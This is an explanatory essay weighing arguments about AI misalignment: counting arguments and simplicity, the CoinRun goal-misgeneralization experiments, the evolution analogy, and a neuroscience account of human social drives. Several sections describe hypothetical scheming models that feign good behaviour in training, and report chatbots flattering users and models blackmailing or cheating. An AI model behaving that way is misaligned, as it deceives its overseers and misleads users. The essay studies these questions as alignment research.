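Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and several other defenders of counting arguments agree that it is a mistake to weight every function equally. In the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay, they propose giving simpler functions more weight. They think this explains why networks generalise and still leaves reason to worry about their goals.

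A small example shows why more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Suppose a program has 20 bits of storage. A rule that takes 10 bits to write down leaves the other 10 free to take any value, so 2^10 = 1,024 settings contain that rule. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings contain it. If we choose a setting at random, the simpler rule is 32 times as likely. In general, a rule that takes *n* bits has a probability of 2^(−*n*). Neural networks also seem to have many more settings for simple functions than for complicated ones, though they don't store rules this tidily.

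This weighting resolves the addition example. A typical way of assigning answers to all 100 million pairs would take about 179 megabytes to write down, while a few lines of code can specify addition. The correct rule therefore gets enormously more weight than any single table of nonsense, so the weighted count can favour the network that learns to add, even though there are so many tables.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that a preference for simplicity doesn't also favour good goals. His example is a program that begins with the words "the goal is". Adding "helpfulness" makes the program longer. Without that addition, the program takes as its goal whatever random contents the computer's memory holds next, which could turn out to mean "aardvark" or "abacus". So the simplest way to specify *a* goal may be to leave the choice to chance. And if the system is clever enough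 to scheme, any of those goals will lead it to behave well in training.

Another participant in the same discussion asks what the counting now adds to the argument. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess close to 60% will be about right. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter when the evidence makes them so improbable. The reply was that we can give each goal a weight and add up the weights, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the total falls on goals unlike ours. That may be true, but the sceptics dispute it, and nobody in the exchange calculates it for a real network.

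Carlsmith gives a reason to think simplicity matters less than this. Any very capable model will already represent ideas such as honesty and reward, because it needs them to predict people and do well in training. To make one of them its goal, training only has to connect the idea to the part of the model that chooses actions. If the model has 2^50 ideas that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes up one of the model's weights, a simpler goal would save at most 50 weights in a model with a trillion.

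But whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how we think training works. Storing 50 extra bits is trivial. In the 20-bit example, though, each extra bit halved the number of settings, and by that standard 50 extra bits would make a goal about 10^15 times less likely. Carlsmith's calculation is reassuring if training mainly finds whatever scores best, however many weights that takes, but much less so if training behaves like a random choice among all the settings that score well. Much of the disagreement about simplicity is over which of these descriptions is more accurate, and neither side can yet settle it.

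Scheming also takes computation that honest behaviour doesn't, because a schemer has to work out why it should play along and keep checking whether it can safely stop. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model that can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If scheming takes ten of those steps, it uses 0.1% of the total. On his assumptions, representing an idea such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the model's weights. He guesses that the lost computation would matter more in training than the extra weights, though he calls this a toy calculation. The estimate is probably too hopeful for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since they have many more steps available. Byrnes thinks the extra effort of deception is real evidence against scheming but might be close to negligible. In his view, anyone asking about a powerful AGI has already assumed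 that it can plan and deceive.

### The coin-collecting game

In a simple game, researchers can see which of two goals training has favoured. The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), which used a platform game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which earned it 10 points. Nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

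The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. As in the key-collecting game, the reward was correct but consistent with two goals, and the agent had learned the unintended one.

The team also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the more often it was placed randomly, the less often the agents ran past it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level, including where it had never seen one.

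Both sides can use this result. It confirms that good behaviour in training can leave a system with the wrong goal, even when the reward is perfect. It also counts heavily against giving equal weight to every rule that fits the training. An agent that had seen a few moved coins could have learned to collect coins in those levels and run in circles everywhere else. Infinitely many odd rules like this fit the training, but the agents learned the simple one.

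Later work complicates the claim that the agent wanted the wrong thing. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When they examined the agent, they found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. If that is right, the agent had learned nothing about coins, because it could score just as well in training without detecting them. It would never have weighed the coin against the right-hand wall.

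Other researchers have tried to fix the problem without hand-picking the varied levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on 100,000 ordinary levels and then went on learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead concentrates on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. The researchers also scored each agent as if a substitute goal had been the real one, using levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Agents that failed at the intended goal still scored well on the substitute, so they were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

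None of these agents could scheme, so the game is limited as evidence about more capable systems. Moving the coin exposes an agent that only goes right, and training can then correct it. But a scheming agent would understand that it was in training and fetch the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't expose it. Byrnes makes the same point, though he concedes to the sceptics that if scheming isn't a realistic possibility for some other reason, counting arguments are negligible evidence for doom.

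### Proteins and random chords

Gyges (2026), in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the forecast of doom to a creationist argument about proteins. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, and most possible chains do nothing useful. Creationists multiply the possibilities, conclude that the chance of a working protein is something like one in 10^77, and infer that somebody must have designed the ones that exist.

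The calculation assumes that the whole protein has to appear at once, but natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, and proteins that work tend to resemble other proteins that work. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. The green one would be fairly easy to get by altering the red one, though nearly impossible to get by shuffling amino acids. Gyges thinks AI developers are in a similar position. They start from human writing and earlier systems, and each new system resembles the last one, so we can't learn anything about the minds they will build by counting the ones they could never reach.

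This is a good answer to anyone who infers near-certain catastrophe directly from the size of Yudkowsky's map, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to do in passages Gyges quotes. It has less force against the four-step argument. Natural selection tests whether a protein works, much as training tests whether a system behaves well, and Gyges explains how a search can find something that passes such a test. But the worry about scheming is that systems with good goals and systems with bad goals pass equally well, and explaining how evolution finds working proteins doesn't help predict which of two equally good ones it will find.

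Gyges claims that nearly all training data comes from people and carries information about what they value. Like Heylighen's similar point about language models, this does give a reason to expect human-like goals more often than goals like making paperclips. Gyges accepts that this doesn't guarantee safety, since many human-like values are bad for humans, and says that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

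*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against equal weights with a puzzle from geometry. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. We then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, and work out how likely it is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the chord is longer than a side only when its midpoint falls within a smaller central circle with a quarter of the area. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and no answer is correct until we know how the chord is chosen.

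Forecasts about goals also change depending on whether we treat every goal, every setting of the weights, or every English description of a goal as equally likely. The post concludes that we should study the process that produces AI systems. Unlike Belrose and Pope, its writer allows that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the arguments are from how training works.

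One commenter objected that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly goals will have a tiny share under almost any method that doesn't build friendliness in. The writer called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied with an example from animals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps nearly all would produce a blob of brain with no legs. Yet the clever animals we know mostly have legs, because legs were useful under the process that produced them. We don't know how hard it would be to set up training so that it favors sparing humanity in the same way.

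The commenter defends counting arguments, but their own figures suggest that the count may matter little once we know how a network was trained. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10^9,999. Starting from a pretrained model raised that chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. The commenter admits to making up these numbers on the spot as an illustration, so they aren't evidence about AI.

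### Which premise carries the weight

The argument's most secure premise is that many goals would produce good behaviour in training. The coin and key games show this for simple agents, and even more goals would do so in a system that could scheme.

Whether few of those goals are acceptable depends on the system and on how much error people can tolerate. If 300 of the 1,000 goals in the example were acceptable instead of 10, training would have to favour each acceptable goal by a factor of only about 2.3, rather than 99, to make the chances even. The standard can be fairly generous for a present-day coding agent, which its developers can retrain, but must be much stricter for a superintelligence.

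The argument depends mostly on the claim that training doesn't favour acceptable goals strongly enough, and we can't settle that by counting possible goals. Training on human text probably favours acceptable goals, while flawed rewards work against them. If a system learns to scheme, we can no longer infer from its good behaviour in training which influence was stronger. So timing matters for the first human-level systems. Training has a better chance of working if it gives a model decent goals before the model understands its situation well enough to scheme than if it tries to correct the model afterwards. Forecasts about a superintelligence are even less certain, because nobody knows how its developers, or earlier AI systems, will train it.

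We need evidence about how strongly a selection process shapes the goals of the minds it produces. So far only one such process, natural selection, has produced minds that everyone agrees are generally intelligent.

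## Human values as a product of evolution

Natural selection makes a gene more common when the animals carrying it leave more copies of it than their rivals leave of theirs. Biologists call an animal's success at this its inclusive genetic fitness, "inclusive" because copies in relatives count too. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the sibling has to gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up.

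In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares base an argument about AI on the fact that animals act on urges rather than working out how to have descendants. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why squirrels hoard nuts. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to have descendants would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are connected. But squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have had brains like that. Those with a slight urge to bury nuts survived a little more often, so the urge spread. The urge doesn't work very well. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of their nuts, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it.

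Human appetites have similar origins. Our ancestors had to eat before anyone understood nutrition, and a taste for sugar was much easier to evolve than a desire for health. Sweetness was a good guide to calories while the sweetest foods were fruit and honey. Sex led to children, and friends were useful allies. People came to want sweetness, sex and friendship for their own sake, and then technology separated them from the results that had made them useful. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraception lets people have sex without having children.

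In *A lot of people want kids*, another essay in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that although many people want children, hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and most tyrants never used their power to father thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. If it proved safe and cheap, they expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept it, although it would eliminate the genes that selection had favoured. In the earlier *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares wrote that anyone who cared only about genetic fitness would be delighted by an offer to kill them and use their atoms to build a machine that would spread their genes as effectively as possible.

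Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a neural network. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves behaviour soonest, which may be a crude impulse instead of the goal the developers intended. They think this is why chatbots flatter people. Raters often rewarded flattery, and the models acquired something like a drive to flatter, so they sometimes flatter even users who are losing touch with reality. A more capable AI might satisfy such drives in ways that do as little for human welfare as contraception does for spreading genes.

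### Two conclusions from one history

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's argument. On his reading, the fact that selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want outside the conditions that produced it. This argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The missed-target claim is that a process that selects for something does not necessarily produce minds that want it. The contingency claim is that human values depend on accidents of our history, so minds with a different history would probably not share them.

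Either claim could be true without the other. If every intelligent species in the galaxy turned out to be kind, kindness would not be contingent, but selection would still have missed its target every time, because being kind is different from wanting to spread one's genes. Conversely, a breeder who selected dogs for a love of tennis balls might hit the target, but that love would still be contingent, because nobody would expect wolves to develop it on their own.

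The forecast of misaligned AI depends on both claims. If training misses its target but most minds end up caring about people anyway, the miss may do little harm. If human values are contingent but training reliably instils the values developers choose, they can choose human values.

Natural selection doesn't plan, so strictly speaking it has no target. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a participant who had argued that people are misaligned with evolution comes to accept that the phrase makes little sense. The participant still thinks the precedent matters, because a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another.

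### Empathy as an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the contingency claim in *Human Values Are Contingent* with the example of people wincing when they see someone else drop a rock on their own toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another, partly to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ape could use its own brain as a model of its neighbour's because the two were so similar. The simulation was never fully separate from the ape's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that friendship, romantic love and love of family later blurred together into a general goodwill.

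Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might have evolved a precise instinct to favour a relative who shares 50% of their genes over one who shares 12.5%, and might have formed alliances with everyone else purely by explicit agreement. Human values also depended on accidents of culture. The belief that God made all human beings helped to end slavery in most of the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have come to care so much about strangers in every possible culture. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They put the chance much lower for an AI that has only learned to predict human text and solve artificial problems. An AI doesn't have a human body or start with a humanlike brain, so it can't begin to understand people by consulting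 its own reactions.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, and we can't learn from human history how many other routes lead to kindness. But even if the conjecture is right, a language model doesn't have to repeat that history, because it learns from people who have already been through it. A modern child can learn that slavery is wrong without living through centuries of missionary work. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the child learns this with a human brain, and that our culture shaped our values only because of how it acted on brains like ours.

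They also compare expecting humanlike values in an AI to expecting blood in a robot arm. A biological arm needs blood, but a robot arm runs on motors and works without it. The comparison fits a language model less well than a machine that only has to lift things, because the model has to reproduce what people write, including their sympathy and their moral arguments. It must somehow represent these things, however unlike a brain it is inside, though this leaves open whether it will act on them.

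### A concept to aim at

In a 2025 essay on the book, Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. But a pretrained language model has concepts of helpfulness and honesty early in its development, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape its motives.

One reply is that our ancestors had a concept that would have served almost as well. They knew what grandchildren were, and someone who aimed above all to have many would have spread more genes than someone who pursued comfort and status. Yet selection did not make this the main human ambition. So having a suitable concept isn't enough for it to become a goal.

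The reply is good, but it leaves out how hard it would be for genes to use the concept. Each person learns what a grandchild is after birth, and different brains may store the idea in different patterns of connections. Genes are fixed before that pattern forms, yet they would have to attach a desire to it. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it acts on the network that already holds the concept. This makes it easier to give a model the intended goal, but also a closely related one. A model that has learned what honesty is has also learned how to seem honest, and if raters can't tell the difference, their rewards will not favour honesty over the appearance of it.

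### Genes, upbringing and training

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's connections directly. Natural selection is therefore more like designing a training program and letting it run unsupervised, so we should expect its results to be hard to predict.

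They think learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is, and that this kind of learning does produce the intended values. For example, if children grow up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict with some confidence that they will come to think so too.

The example is less reassuring than it looks, because people are born with drives that no teacher chose. The medieval church condemned lending at interest, and Christian merchants became skilled at disguising it. Their upbringing had taught them to condemn the practice, perhaps even sincerely, but it had not removed their desire for profit. A language model probably starts with fewer such drives, but later training for success at tasks could give it some.

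Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the critique of counting arguments, thinks the ice-cream story makes the wrong comparison. Our ancestors on the savannah never encountered ice cream, whereas a modern child eats it, enjoys it and learns to want more. The story therefore compares two learners with different experiences, but the worry about AI is usually that a single trained system will behave differently in new circumstances. Pope expects two separately trained systems to differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so he thinks the story makes training look less predictable than it is. The main lesson he draws from it is that developers should not reward AIs for bad behaviour. He concedes that this isn't easy, especially when the reward comes from another model whose workings nobody fully understands.

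That concession matters because the flattering chatbots went wrong in this way, with raters rewarding something they should not have. Pope's comparison is also less reassuring for an AI that keeps learning after its release, because it would be in much the same position as the child with the ice cream.

Jacob Buckman defends the evolutionary comparison on mathematical grounds. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, he argues that under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any inherited trait follows the slope of fitness. The usual equation for a single trait is

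Δ*z* = *G* × d(ln *W*)/d*z*,

where *z* is the average value of the trait, *G* is its heritable variation and *W* is average fitness. Gradient descent changes each weight *w* by

Δ*w* = −*η* × d*L*/d*w*,

where *L* is the network's error and *η* is the size of the step. Both move a little way in the direction that improves the score.

But the equations don't show what *z* and *w* do. A gene helps to build a brain that then learns for decades, while a weight is part of the finished mind. Buckman himself raises a related difficulty, which is that large language models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. So the resemblance between the equations does little to weaken Barnett and colleagues' objection.

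### Correcting mistakes along the way

Developers can also look for problems in advance. They can test a model in thousands of situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour, examine parts of its internal workings, and change the rewards. Natural selection could not adjust early humans' taste for sugar in anticipation of a time when sugar would be abundant. For this reason, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes animal breeding as the closer precedent. Breeders have made dogs far friendlier to people than wolves are, but they haven't had to test how a dog would behave if it had more power than its owner.

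Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that engineers have tools that evolution lacked. In *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he says the precedent was meant to illustrate one difficulty, not to show that people will fail because evolution did. He then restates that difficulty without mentioning evolution. Selecting minds for success, he argues, tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance in a way that works during training. He says that present models show signs of such drives, and that when developers fix bad behaviour, they often seem to cover up the problem without reaching its cause. His example is a model whose restraint breaks down when the user switches to Portuguese.

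This is a better argument, because researchers can check it on real models. It also has counterexamples, such as InstructGPT, whose English training carried over to French. To predict whether a correction will last, we need to know which kind of result is more common, and whether that changes as models become more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrections will eventually have to work the first time, because a superintelligence that turned against people would win. Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates harmless systems from unstoppable ones. They point to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and argue that AIs will probably pass through a similar stage in which people can still learn from their mistakes. They say that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what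 went wrong and fixed it.

Pope gives a reason to expect such a stage in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which its good behaviour no longer holds. Pope argues that human abilities leapt ahead because culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, which put to use a huge capacity for learning that had previously been wasted. He doubts that AI research has a comparable unused capacity that anyone could suddenly unlock.

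If he is right, the precedent implies that developers of the first human-level systems will have more time to correct mistakes than the book suggests. They may still miss some, and their corrections may not work in a superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticisms Bensinger was answering, grants that the work may fall short but asks how anyone can be so sure that it will. Human evolution doesn't justify that confidence, because natural selection involved no attempt to correct mistakes in advance.

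### Can the argument be tested?

Barnett and colleagues also argue that nothing could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model's misbehavior as evidence of alien drives, but say its good behavior shows only that training taught it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot could explain the cookies, but so could many other motives, and without specific evidence the plot isn't plausible. Writing in November 2025, they add that millions of people use AIs every day in unfamiliar situations and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

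The comparison depends on an assumption that the two sides dispute. We trust the colleague partly because we know what people are generally like, and we don't yet know this about AIs. A friendly manner would also be weak evidence about a system that had a reason to pretend.

Still, the complaint has force. Carlsmith agrees that people worried about AI tend to treat bad behaviour as evidence while giving no credit for good behaviour. If a model's cheating in a new situation should make us more worried, its honesty in one should make us at least a little less worried. Barnett and colleagues also notice that the bad behaviour listed in the book's supplement, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is distinctly human. It therefore fits the theory that models pick up human drives, good and bad, at least as well as the theory that their drives are alien. But a drive's human origin would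 not make it safe, since a superintelligence with an ordinary human desire for domination could be as dangerous as one with a bizarre desire.

The missed-target claim implies that present agents will often pursue something that merely went along with the intended goal in training, as the coin-collecting agent did when it ran to the right. The claim about superintelligence is harder to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive differences to appear only when a system has options that nobody can safely give it. A prediction that can't be tested in advance may still be true, but confidence in it should depend on the claims that researchers can test.

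### Has evolution failed?

Some writers reject the premise that human evolution went wrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that the outcome should be judged by reproductive success. By his estimate, humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually destroyed the urge to reproduce, he says, we might expect to find the ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs that had lost that urge.

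Critics reply that Cannell uses the wrong measure of evolutionary success. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to competing versions, whether or not the species grows. Suppose that carriers of a gene have 1% more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's fertility. In a simple model where offspring inherit the gene from one parent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation. The gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, even if the population shrinks throughout. Judged by relative frequency, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing, however large the population is.

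Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't matter, since humans have not failed on any reasonable one. In the dialogue that followed, his critic argued that the present population may be a side effect of technology, which people developed to get other things they wanted and which for a time also multiplied their DNA. The critic thought we should judge what people really want by what they do when they no longer need children or genes to get it. Cannell considers this speculation about the future, not evidence of failure so far.

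Cannell's view suggests that an AI whose drives only roughly match the intended goal can still produce excellent results. His critic expects those results to last only until the AI has better ways of satisfying those drives. Both could be right at different times, if the first human-level systems do a great deal of good and a later superintelligence abandons the people it had served.

Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. Individual people vary widely in how much they want children, but a large population averages out the extremes. If a single AI took over, he says, the right comparison would be with one medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that such a world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard, and accepts that this implies a high risk of catastrophe.

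### What one precedent is worth

Human evolution shows that a process can select for something over millions of years without making the minds it produces want that thing, even once they understand what they were selected for. Anyone who assumes that an AI must want whatever earned it reward has to explain why people are different.

One case is a poor basis for estimating how often selection misses its target in intelligent minds. Suppose we start by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which makes our estimate for the next case 50%. After one miss in one case, Laplace's rule of succession raises the estimate to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 67%. But this assumes that training an AI is another case of the same kind. If we think there is only a one-in-five chance of that, and that otherwise evolution is no evidence about AI, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 50%, or about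 53%. The equal starting weights are arbitrary, as they were for goals, but no sensible choice of weights would justify near-certainty from one loosely similar case.

Squirrels and beavers don add much to the count. Selection gave them simple drives, but they could never have understood genetic fitness, and the dispute is about minds that understand the intended goal. The 67% is also only the chance of missing the target by any amount, even a harmless one. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore reasonably describes as "barely justified" the step from odd human tastes to AI that is badly misaligned however people train it.

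The evolutionary precedent would be more relevant if models kept pursuing crude substitutes for goals they clearly understood, if they dropped their good behaviour whenever they gained a new ability, or if corrections repeatedly failed in settings the developers hadn't thought of. It would also be more relevant if reinforcement learning on tasks came to dominate training and human text played a smaller part, because training would then select behaviour more by how well it succeeded.

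Other results would count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. Developers could test this by recording predictions of how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, then checking how often they are right. Consistent success, especially with increasingly capable models, would weaken the missed-target claim. The contingency claim needs a different test, such as whether agents that have never learned from human writing develop anything like concern for one another. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* mentions that some people who hear that kindness came from tribal life want to train AIs in artificial tribes. Even if that produced cooperative agents, researchers would need to find out whether their concern extended to humans.

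Differences between people are also evidence about how reliably a process can produce values. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people's values differ a good deal, and that an engineer who wanted the same result every time would see this as a bad sign. How bad a sign it is depends on how much people differ in their concern for one another, which is the value that matters most here.

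## Why most people care about others, and what exceptions show

Most people will go out of their way to help a friend, and feel guilty if they hurt one. A small minority seem to feel little desire to help and little guilt, though they may be as intelligent as anyone else. Some pessimists about AI use this contrast to argue that human concern for others needs particular inherited brain mechanisms and a reasonably normal upbringing. If these differ slightly, they argue, a person can grow up with normal intelligence and hardly any concern for others. They conclude that we shouldn't expect an AI to care about people just because it is intelligent, since it would have neither the brain nor the childhood.

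This argument from sensitive dependence claims that people need certain mechanisms to care about others, and that small changes to those mechanisms can have large effects. The first claim could be true without the second, just as a car needs an engine but will run with a slightly worn one. If human concern is similar, developers who understood roughly how it worked might get a decent result from a rough copy. But if small changes can have large effects, even a nearly right copy could produce a mind with no concern at all.

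### An innate reward for being liked

Byrnes, who defended counting arguments against Belrose and Pope, has tried to work out the mechanisms. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and learns during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify in some detail. These circuits supply innate rewards, such as pleasure in eating when hungry, and penalties, such as pain. As in the reinforcement learning of AI systems, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it.

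Byrnes suggests that one of these circuits produces much of our social behaviour. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes four kinds of reward this circuit would give, depending on whether we see another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person is not thinking about us | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: we enjoy their happiness and dislike their suffering | Approval Reward: we enjoy being liked and dislike being disliked |
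| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: we enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: we enjoy picking fights with them |

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward has an enormous influence on everyday life. It gives us pleasure when people we like or admire think well of us, even when we only imagine their reaction. He uses spiders to explain how this could happen. Genes can build a circuit that detects the sight of a large spider, but not one that detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, we could solve the problem by shutting our eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain therefore generalises before it issues a reward or penalty, so just thinking about a spider can trigger the circuit. Imagining a friend's admiration likewise gives us a weak version of the pleasure we get from real praise. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he says he wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this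 10,000 times a day, though nobody has measured it.

If he is right, this explains why people follow rules in private and take pride in doing so. It would also affect which desires we identify with. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. She will probably think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit if her friends admire the outdoors, and the reverse if they are bookish.

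An ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, which is compatible with breaking them whenever nobody is looking. The button responds only to what an observer sees, whereas Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans.

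Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, scientists haven't identified the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies. He also says there could just as well have been two or seven circuits as one. One reader asked how a desire for approval could lead people to punish a harmless breach of fashion before they had learned that punishing others wins approval. Byrnes answered that punishment probably started with ordinary quarrels over things people disliked. In his account, others then learned to read anger at an offender as a sign of what someone valued, and could win approval by showing that anger themselves.

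Another reader suggested that people would seek approval even without an innate drive to do so, because pleasing one's community is a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. On this view, it might be worth tipping a waiter in a restaurant we will never revisit, in case he can someday help us. Byrnes replied that a capable agent would learn the exceptions to such a policy, as he himself has learned when he can go out in the snow without boots. He also thinks the desire for approval appears too early in life, and is too hard to switch off, to be merely a calculation.

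### Why pessimism about AI sounds strange

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why arguments for AI catastrophe strike many people as bizarre. Those arguments usually describe a consequentialist agent, one that chooses actions by searching for those that best bring about the future it wants. If such an agent wants to cure cancer, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to keep wanting that until it succeeds. People rarely protect their goals this way, and most are glad that their values changed as they grew up. On Byrnes's account, we judge our own desires largely by whether people we admire would approve of them, and those people may well approve of a change of heart.

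Byrnes thinks that when people seem to accept something unpleasant now for a later reward, they usually get some reward at once. Someone saving for three months to buy a car, for example, feels proud and tells friends about the plan. People are suspicious of anyone who pursues a distant goal without approval along the way. When someone takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity, strangers often assume that person really wants the money and status.

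Byrnes makes a similar point about institutions. Courts and police forces work partly because most officials take pride in following the rules and will punish colleagues who break them. If about 99% of people are like this, he argues, they have a realistic chance of controlling the other 1%. He gives no source for these figures, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If everyone followed the rules only when it benefited them, the people enforcing the rules would need others to watch them, and those watchers would need watching too.

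This explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Byrnes predicts that the first superintelligence will be ruthless because he expects it to be a reinforcement-learning agent without Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine. He accepts that language models behave in some ways like people with Approval Reward, because they imitate people, but takes no position on whether this will last as the models become more powerful.

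One reader objected that Byrnes treats callousness as the natural state of an intelligent mind and kindness as an optional extra. The reader argued that the only general intelligence we know of is deeply social, and that in humans the ability to understand and outmanoeuvre people is closely tied to empathy. Byrnes answered that people routinely understand others without empathizing with them. Jailers lock cells because they understand that prisoners want to get out, and torturers rely on their victims' ability to suffer. He also pointed to people who seem to have little concern for anyone.

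### How common is psychopathy?

Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, self-centredness and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopathic. The rate was higher among men than women, and higher in samples from organisations than in student or community samples.

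The estimate also depends heavily on the measure. It is only about 1% with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the most widely used instrument. The clinician interviews the person at length, studies their life history and scores them on 20 items. A total of 30 is a common threshold for psychopathy. By contrast, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites studies that report rates of 6%, 12% or 21% in some groups.

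Much of this variation comes from using different cutoffs for traits that people have to different degrees. If scores follow a bell curve, 4.5% of people score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and 1% more than 2.3. The 1% aren't a different kind of person from the other 3.5%, so Byrnes's division of people into those who care about norms and those who don't is too neat. Neither figure measures how many people lack concern for others, since someone can reach the cutoff partly by being impulsive or reckless.

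This gradual variation is some evidence against the combination-lock picture. If a small change were enough to make the mechanism fail completely, we might expect people to form two distinct groups. Scores that vary gradually look more like the result of many small influences, although a questionnaire that adds up 20 items could hide a sharper division.

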